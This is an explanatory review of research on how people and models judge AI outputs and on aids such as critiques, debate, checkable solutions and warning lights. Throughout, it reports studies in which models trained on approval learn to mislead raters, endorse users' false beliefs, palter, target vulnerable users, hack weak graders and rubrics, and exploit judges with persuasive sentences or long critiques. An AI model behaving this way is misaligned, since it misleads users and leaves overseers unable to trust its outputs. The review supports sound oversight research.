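Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times, with no detectable difference between them. With feedback, people became more cautious, but in the first experiment most of them still followed an assistant they had just seen fail four times.

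The rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. After four correct answers and feedback, the assistant still persuaded two-thirds of participants to abandon a correct answer that they had been, on average, about 95% sure of. An assistant with a good record can therefore do more harm when it is wrong.

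A good record seems to preserve trust more than build it. In the fourth experiment, when people disagreed with the AI assistant in their first conversation, before it had any record, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. They did so 90% of the time after it had given four right answers, which was not a significant increase, but only 55% of the time after two right and two wrong. A perfect record made little difference when other participants played the adviser. These human advisers persuaded people 51% of the time with a perfect record and 45% with a mixed one. Perhaps they could not explain even the right answers convincingly.

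People were better at resisting false claims when they were sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the record could not affect the comparison. They estimate that when people were 90% confident, the AI assistant was about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about 1 point. This fits a simple strategy of relying on one's own knowledge and otherwise deferring to the assistant.

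Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so this is weak evidence about professionals. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers, and the assistant was trying to persuade them, which may have made its errors more convincing than ordinary mistakes.

Feedback helped because the assistant's mistakes were frequent and the correct answer appeared immediately. Neither condition is likely when people supervise a very good model. If a model is right 98% of the time, someone who learns whether 20 of its answers were correct has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes.

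## What happens when models are trained on human approval

When a doctor wrongly accepts a chatbot's answer, the harm is usually limited to one patient. But if a developer trains the model on that doctor's approval, the model becomes more likely to give similar wrong answers to everyone who uses it afterwards.

### Correctness, approval and the proxy for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards. The first is correctness, which is what the developer wants, such as a program that passes every test. The second is human approval, which is whether a person accepts the output, usually while working alone and short of time. The third is an automatic proxy for approval, usually a reward model that predicts people's verdicts, which developers use because asking people about every output would cost too much. Training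 directly optimizes only the proxy.

The proxy may mispredict what people approve, which developers can discover by showing people a sample of outputs. People may also approve wrong outputs, and showing them more outputs won't reveal those mistakes.

Suppose a share a of a model's answers is right, and judges accept right answers at the hit rate H and wrong ones at the false-positive rate F. Then

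approval = aH + (1 − a)F

In the invented example below, half of the answers are wrong. Training makes the wrong answers more polished but doesn't correct any of them.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 48% |
| Approval | 60% | 69% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | 25% | 35% |
| Discrimination, d' | 1.81 | 1.33 |

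A developer who saw only the rise in approval and assumed the judges were as reliable as before would conclude that accuracy had risen to 65%.

Judging by the same numbers, this is likely to happen when the model can't find the right answer. Replacing a plain wrong answer with a right one raises the chance of approval by 60 points, while polishing the wrong answer adds only 18, so training should mostly favour right answers when the model can find them. When it can't, polishing is the only way to gain approval. Once the wrong answers are polished, correcting one adds only 42 points, which weakens the incentive to be right.

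### When training strengthens a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics for one kind of misleading answer. Sycophancy, as they define it, is endorsing a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, training changes the probability of each reply according to its reward, r:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose 30% of a model's replies endorse a user's mistake, and the reward model scores them one point higher than replies that correct it. Training raises the share of endorsements to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2. If corrections scored one point higher instead, the same training with β = 1 would lower the share to 14%.

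Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a wrong guess or an unjustified objection from the user. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that didn't. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies higher average scores on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring reply from ever larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others.

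So optimizing for reward would have made the replies more truthful on most questions. The study tested reward models, not the people whose preferences they were trained on, and some false replies may have scored high only because a reward model couldn't identify the correct answer.

### Judging the same model before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested real people. For the reading task, they used questions from QuALITY, the short-story test used in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, with two options per question. A small version of Llama 2 chose an option and argued for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and one that had learned from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

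For the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. In a pilot study, human judges typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

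| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the readers ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

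If accuracy stayed the same, the changes in approval and mistakes together imply that the students accepted correct programs about as often as before and that nearly all the extra approval went to wrong ones, as in the invented example. So people didn't simply become more willing to accept everything. By the same calculation, readers in the first row accepted right answers roughly 10 points less often after the model was trained, so their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell even further.

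The students put slightly more effort into checking the programs the model wrote after training, spending 558 seconds on them compared with 540 before and writing slightly more tests. But these programs were harder to read because they had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests. One wrong program passed all four of a student's tests but only 27% of the full set.

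In the reading task, the model invented evidence even before training, but this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, it fit the argument better. One wrong answer about academic publishing cited made-up economic statistics, which led the reader to accept it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Accuracy improved, and people's false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests the cause was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

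### How expert the judges were

The students come closest to experts. They studied computer science or electronic engineering and had experience with Python, but they were not professional programmers. The readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. Understanding a short story takes no specialist training, but these readers lacked time.

Both groups were probably more careful than typical raters. The researchers began with 45 readers and 20 programmers and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. Professionals with more time might still have done much better. The programmers in *FindTheFlaws*, who had tested each program first, accepted only 8% of arguments with the wrong verdict. But that was a different task, and nobody had trained GPT-4 to get past those programmers' tests.

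### The missing story

Wen and colleagues presented their result as emerging from standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that the trained model nearly always chose the same letter, whatever the question.

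The code turned out to keep only the opening of each story, about a tenth of the average story's length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself.

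In the invented example, this is like removing the 60-point gain for a right answer and leaving only the 18 points for polish. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise one.

Chandna and colleagues reran the ChatbotArena version of the reading task with the full story for both models. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

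Wen and colleagues replied that the design was intentional. They argued that shortened inputs are common in popular training software and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. A reward model that isn't given the story stands in for a human rater who has no time to read it.

The argument about hurried raters is a reasonable case for withholding the story from the reward model, though even a hurried rater can look up a quotation. It is not a reason to withhold the story from the model answering the question, and a developer who wanted correct answers would try to provide it. The original paper did not mention either restriction.

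The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, did not repeat the human study, and changed the base model at the same time as their other changes. In a further run, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but restored the missing-story problems. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as it had in the original experiment. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original pattern, and the change of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

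The researchers also tested for misleading text by looking for reward that rises while accuracy falls, but this test is too narrow. In the invented example, accuracy never falls, yet judges accept many more wrong answers. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people find its wrong answers more convincing after training.

The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain that model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect.

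Both sides accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They disagree about how strong its effect is in ordinary training, where a model usually has the information it needs. The false-positive rates were measured with real people, but those people were judging models trained under unusually bad conditions, so the rates are a poor estimate of what RLHF does to a commercial chatbot.

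### Claims that the rater cannot check

A model may mislead people even when it has the right information. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. A simulated customer wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product, then recorded whether it claimed the product had the feature. These are the results for a small Llama 3 model.

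| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Assuming the three cases are equally common, the assistant's information supported 73% of its claims before training and 39% afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

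The assistant does not seem to have lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to estimate how probable it considered each statement, then compared those probabilities with its claims:

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the two. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the model's own estimates, and an index near 1 means that they are unrelated. It rose by about 0.29 after training.

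The assistant claimed that some products had the feature when its information showed they didn't, so missing information can't explain those claims. But as in the reading task, whoever rated the reply could not see the truth. The experiment also deliberately created a conflict between honesty and satisfaction. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four tracked kinds of misleading language became only 8 to 10 points more common, compared with 27 to 58 points in the shop.

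In the shop, paltering increased the most. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. It also harmed customers' choices more after training than before. An expert who checked each sentence of such a reply would find nothing false, and would have to notice what was missing. These results are less certain than the counts of false claims, because a language model labelled the replies and people agreed very little about which ones were misleading.

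Raters also can't see how a model arrived at its answer. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how this can distort step-by-step explanations. If people want a model to solve problems using a certain method, a reward model may give higher scores to explanations that only appear to follow that method, and training then makes such explanations more common.

Telling a model to persuade honestly may not be enough to stop it from misleading people. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports experiments with cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, in which a model was rewarded only for persuading a simulated listener. The model learned misleading shortcuts, and training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Guidance in the prompt and examples of honest persuasion were not reliable safeguards.

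### Feedback from users and from paid raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to feedback from users rather than paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), models trained on simulated users' feedback reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

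The best-known case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how the updated model encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

Shapira and colleagues suggest, but did not test, one reason why users' ratings might be worse than independent raters'. People who rate replies to their own questions may reward agreement with their misconceptions, which an independent rater is less likely to share. An expert rater should be even less likely to share them, but may still prefer a reply that seems kind or supportive.

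### Newer tests with stand-in judges

More recent experiments avoid the missing-story problem, though most replace the human judge with a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics. Its only reward for correctness came from a weaker Gemini model, which read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

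The trained model began slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67% and rose to a peak of about 73%. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training on the correct answers instead produced an accuracy of 77%.

This is better evidence about ordinary training, because both models had the whole problem and the trained model was capable of doing better. Training on approval helped at first and became harmful only when it continued for too long. Unfortunately, developers need to know the right answers to tell when to stop, and approval matters most as a training signal in fields where nobody knows them.

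An expert could check the model's progress from time to time. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this with strong Claude models as the expert. Weaker models learned to write short stories or plans for AI safety experiments, and a weak model graded their work. The expert's scores rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps. At best, training with the weak grader achieved 8% of the possible improvement on stories and 39% on plans.

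Ye and Benton achieved all of the possible improvement by regularly retraining the grader on the expert's written comments about recent work. This took a third as many expert reviews for stories, and a tenth as many for plans, as having the expert grade everything. Comments worked much better than scores alone. The method closes the gap between the grader and the expert, but it can't correct the expert's mistakes, because the expert's score is the target.

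Detailed marking schemes are another way to put expert judgment into a reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. A checking model decided which criteria each answer met, and three stronger models reviewed its decisions.

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the rejection rate rose from 63% to 75%. The most common error was crediting an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better checker, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

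Even with the better checker, judges that used the marking scheme preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more of the points in the scheme but were less factually correct, less relevant and less concise. This may be because the scheme mostly rewarded answers for including things. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar trade-off in political persuasion, where models that made more claims also made more false ones.

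Explanations can also mislead model judges, as they can people. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models judged answers with and without an explanation. A plain, plausible explanation made them reject wrong answers 12.7 points less often on average, and a deliberately persuasive one had about the same effect. Two of the models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had an explanation.

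### Doctors who preferred the less accurate model

Very few studies compare what experts approve with what a training method improves. One exception, *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared models that suggest fertility treatment. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored highest on an automatic check of the structured parts of each treatment decision. Two expert reviewers, who did not know which model had written which plan, chose that model's plan as best in 26% of cases. They chose the plan from a simpler model, trained only to imitate examples, in 51%, and the plan in the patient's records in 23%.

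If a developer had used these preferences as the reward, training would have favoured the model with the lower automatic score. That might not have been a mistake, because the reviewers rated the simpler model slightly higher for reasoning and for how practical its treatments were, qualities that an automatic check of separate fields can easily miss. However, those differences could be due to chance (p = 0.07 and 0.06), and the reviewers saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. The study used past cases, so it can't show which model's plans would have led to more successful treatment.

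## Aids for the judge: critiques, debate, checkable solutions and warnings

Training a model on human approval works only as well as people judge its answers, so researchers have looked for ways to help them judge. A judge might get a list of an answer's faults, a second model's argument against it, a solution that is easier to check, or a warning that the answer is doubtful. Another language model usually supplies this help, so the judge also has to decide whether to believe it.

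### Critiques and invented faults

A critique points out specific faults in an answer. It should favour the truth because one alleged fault is easier to check than a whole answer. If a critic claims that a program crashes on an empty list, a programmer can run the program on one. A critic can object to a correct program only by inventing a fault, which the same kind of test should expose.

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques. OpenAI extended this idea with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that comments on code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To train it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, describe them, and then rank several critiques of each program. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could more easily tell a useful critique from one that only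 sounded thorough.

Contractors from the same pool also reviewed programs without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know particular programming libraries.

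CriticGPT also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than the contractors did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments. Their critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone. They had fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, but more than those of unaided contractors.

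The harm from a critic's invented faults depends on whether the reader checks them. In a hypothetical example, a critic finds the real bug in 80% of faulty programs and invents a bug in 30% of good ones.

| | Good programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | Discrimination, d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader without a critic | 95% | 50% | 1.64 |
| Reader who believes every critique | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |
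| Reader who sees through three-quarters of the invented bugs | 92.5% | 20% | 2.28 |

The reader who believes every critique accepts far fewer faulty programs but becomes worse at telling good programs from faulty ones. A high catch rate alone therefore doesn't show that a critic helps.

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the rating was similarly low only 6% of the time.

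Part of that gap probably comes from selection. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had objected to, whereas the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. Picking out suspicious answers is useful, but it differs from helping people judge a given answer better. These answers also had no reference labels, so some critiques may have misled contractors into marking down good ones.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

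More recent experiments have mostly used models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its solutions. A weaker model then judged whether each solution was right, with or without comments from a critic. The critic could agree with the solution, so it didn't have to invent faults.

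The critic helped in three of the five model pairings, raising the judge's score (an average of F1 for right and wrong solutions) by 7 to 16 points. In these three pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. So the critic made the judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious.

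In the other two pairings, the critic made no clear difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so it had little to add. These judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had commented, and summarised the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. With only five pairings, it is hard to know which problem mattered more, or whether the successful models were just more capable in general.

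A human expert could face both problems. A critic that is worse at medicine than the doctor can add little, and a doctor who trusts the critic may stop checking. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before using a critic. They also found that one critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

A harder test is whether a critic still helps when a model is being trained to win the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues repeated their mathematics training with a critic, keeping the weaker model as judge. The same Gemini model wrote the solutions and criticized them. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

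Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, which closes about 45% of the gap to training on the correct answers. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps, so choosing when to stop mattered less. The judge also remained better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In early runs, however, the critic learned to exploit the judge's bias towards longer critiques. Its critiques kept growing, and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They describe a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which solutions became more accurate but the critic won with spurious objections.

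### Debate about a story the judge can't read

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges. Debate should favour the truth if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. A debater who makes a false claim then risks losing when the opponent refutes it, so training models to win should teach them to avoid false claims.

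*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate with human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, the short-story test. Debaters could read the story, but judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Debate was compared with consultancy, in which a single person argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, there was no difference in accuracy between the two.

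The mistakes give some reason to think that debate would improve with more skilful debaters. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence that a more skilful one might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would probably do this more often.

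Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found this pattern with models. They made debaters and consultants more persuasive by generating up to 16 arguments and keeping the one that another model expected to convince the judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. Their main results on QuALITY were:

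| Judge | Without help | With a consultant | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The 21 people who judged in the final test had done well in a training phase. Letting them question the debaters made no difference to their accuracy.

These judges lacked only the story, and debate supplied the relevant parts of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with only models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge couldn't see a source text, debate also beat answering without help, but judges did best when they could read the text themselves. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden, debate was at most slightly better than letting a weaker judge answer alone.

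### Why a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat

Someone who reads one chatbot's answer and decides whether to accept it is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But most chatbots are right more than half the time. If the consultant is right on a share a of two-option questions, a judge with hit rate H and false-positive rate F achieves

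accuracy = aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

In an invented example, a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The same judge picks the right side of a debate 76% of the time.

| | Consultant right on 50% | Consultant right on 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 50% | 85% |
| Judge with a consultant | 65% | 82.5% |
| Judge with a debate | 76% | 76% |

Debate leads by 11 points in the first column and trails by 6.5 in the second, although the judge is equally skilled in both. Deferring to the consultant doesn't help a judge when the consultant is wrong half the time, but it is a good strategy when the consultant is usually right, and debate may disrupt it.

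Michael and colleagues chose the even split to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to argue equally well for true and false answers. The split also keeps judges from guessing which answer is right. Recchia and colleagues report that Sudhir and colleagues (2025) criticise this design as a benchmark and propose measuring how strongly a method rewards telling the truth over deceiving the judge.

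A harder baseline for debate to beat is "open consultancy", in which the consultant argues for the answer it prefers. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, that answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and debate lost much of its advantage. Open consultancy led to higher accuracy than debate on tasks with a text hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, the best judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with the consultant.

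Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for supervision, though. Judges agreed with the open consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right, so they were hardly checking it. When they also heard an opponent, they accepted somewhat fewer right answers but rejected many more wrong ones. In the invented example with a model that is right 85% of the time, the judge accepts 9 wrong answers per 100 questions with a consultant and fewer than 4 with a debate. However, the judge also rejects about 20 right answers with a debate, compared with 8 or 9 with a consultant.

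Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected answers. A developer can easily generate more answers, so losing some good ones may be acceptable if fewer bad ones get rewarded. But a patient may be worse off if their doctor rejects a correct diagnosis.

This makes the results from Elasky and colleagues more impressive. They compared their critic with open consultancy, let the judge see everything, and still found clear gains in three pairings, without the judge rejecting more right answers.

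### Debates with judges who already have an opinion

People often already have beliefs about the subject when they judge a model's answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested this with claims about COVID-19, using online participants who either accepted or doubted the scientific consensus. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The gain from debate was similar for both groups.

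In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used newer models and less familiar topics. Across five experiments, 507 people without relevant expertise judged claims about scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" and supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

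Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and changed from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, which was not a significant change. The improvement after debate looks large partly because that group started so low. Answering at random the second time would have brought the group to about 50%, which would account for more than half of the gain. The final scores of the two groups differ by about 9 points, but the percentages suggest there were only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so that difference could easily be due to chance. The COVID-19 experiment is better evidence that debate beats consultancy, because its two groups started at nearly the same level.

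Participants who were confident after the debate were more often right. Among all participants who read debates, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of verdicts were correct, rising to 75% for verdicts given with at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of verdicts were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would need several times as many judges to get the same number of verdicts. Combining several people's verdicts and giving confident ones more weight raised accuracy to 65%.

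No judge in these debates was an expert in the subject of the question, so nobody knows whether a cardiologist would judge two models' arguments about a heart condition better than one model's explanation. The ten-point gains on QuALITY are a poor guide because those judges couldn't see the story, whereas a cardiologist already has much of the relevant knowledge and would gain less from quotations. But a cardiologist could tell a sound rebuttal from an empty one, which lay judges often can't. The most informative test would show experts a model's preferred answer, with and without an opponent arguing against it, and count how many wrong answers they accept.

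### Solutions written to be checked

Developers can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) did this with a "prover-verifier game". Elasky and colleagues describe the training as repeatedly improving a prover, which writes solutions, so that a small verifier model can evaluate them. The hope is that solutions a small model can evaluate will also be easy for people to follow.

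Such training may reduce accuracy somewhat. A prover that must use arguments a small verifier can follow may have to give up a clever method that would have produced the right answer. The training also aims for both a right answer and a readable argument, while ordinary training on correct answers aims only for the first.

Making a model's solutions easier to check can be worthwhile even if it makes the model less accurate. Suppose one model is right on 90 of 100 problems, but its solutions are so hard to follow that readers accept 70% of the wrong ones. Another is right on only 85, but readers accept just 20% of its wrong solutions. Readers would accept 7 wrong solutions from the first model and 3 from the second. If nobody checks the solutions, the more accurate model is better.

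A readable solution can still be wrong. Elasky and colleagues point out that prover-verifier games aim to make reasoning legible, which is different from making the conclusion true. If the small verifier misses the same kinds of error as human readers, training against it won't remove them. Formal proof checking avoids this problem, but only in fields where a machine can check the work.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* treats a person's conversation with one model as a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. For example, if a check passes a false claim 30% of the time and the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, a false claim survives one round at most 40% of the time and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. If all five checks depend on the same mistaken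 assumption, however, they are little better than one.

The debates about short stories used a simple form of checkable evidence. Software checked whether each quotation came from the story, and judges knew to trust only the ones that did. Khan and colleagues think their results depend on this, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right. Genuine quotations can still mislead if a debater leaves out an important one. An opponent can then supply it, so checkable evidence and debate work better together.

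### Warning lights for doctors

A simpler aid is to tell the judge which answers to doubt. Qazi's group, whose earlier trial showed how much planted errors misled physicians, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each of the 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained a serious planted error.

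Half the physicians saw only the advice. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registered plan, the rating was the average confidence of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

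Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Warnings are one of the few aids that have helped trained professionals in a randomised trial. The score covers all six cases, so if the warnings made no difference to the three with sound advice, they added about 15 points on the others. But the published summary doesn't report the two kinds of case separately. The warnings may also have made physicians doubt good advice, or a reassuring light may have helped them accept it.

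The trial can't show that the traffic lights caused the improvement either, because the same physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, which alone might have made them more careful. A third group that saw only the general accuracy would have settled this.

A bigger uncertainty is how well the warnings work when the models behind them make the same mistake as the adviser. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85%, and two of the three models share its error and are 95% confident in the wrong diagnosis. The light turns red only if the third model's confidence is below 65%. If the third model is 80% confident, the average is 90% and the light is orange, which is too mild a warning for a wrong diagnosis. If all three are certain, the light is green, and the physician sees apparently independent support for a wrong answer.

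The trial didn't test this, because people had planted the errors and there was no particular reason to expect the three models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, the errors would be ChatGPT's own, and one of the three models giving the warnings, GPT-5.1, would be checking its own work. Models from other companies may be more independent, but they are trained on much of the same text and could have the same gaps in their knowledge of rare diseases. A better test would use mistakes that ChatGPT made without prompting and report how often the light was red when the advice was wrong.

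### Models as judges

Models are much cheaper judges than experts, and most recent work on critiques and debate uses them, but they too have weaknesses. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 models score wrong solutions to mathematics problems from 0 to 5. They then added a persuasive sentence unrelated to the mathematics, such as a claim that an expert had validated the solution, and had the models score the solutions again.

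The persuasive wording often raised scores, by up to 8% in the worst combination of judge, problem set and technique. The most effective technique was to claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. In the cases where it worked, it raised scores by an average of 3.6%, or roughly 0.1 points out of 5. Combining two techniques could raise the score by more than 10%. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion only partly helped, and asking it to reason before scoring tended to make the problem worse, because the judge used the persuasive claim in its reasoning.

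The averages leave out the cases where persuasion lowered scores. Persuasive sentences raised the average score GPT-4o gave in only 14 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set, and lowered its scores by about 0.7% on average across all 42. Claims that most people agreed with the solution had an especially negative effect, lowering its scores on every problem set.

Even without persuasive language, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong solutions average scores between 3.9 and 4.4 out of 5, and GPT-4o gave them between 2.6 and 3.3. Some partial credit is reasonable when most of the steps are correct, but a developer who rewarded the solutions GPT-3.5 scored highly would reward many wrong answers, with or without flattery. Both models are old, and newer ones may be harder to persuade.

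Debate doesn't reliably make a model judge more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance.

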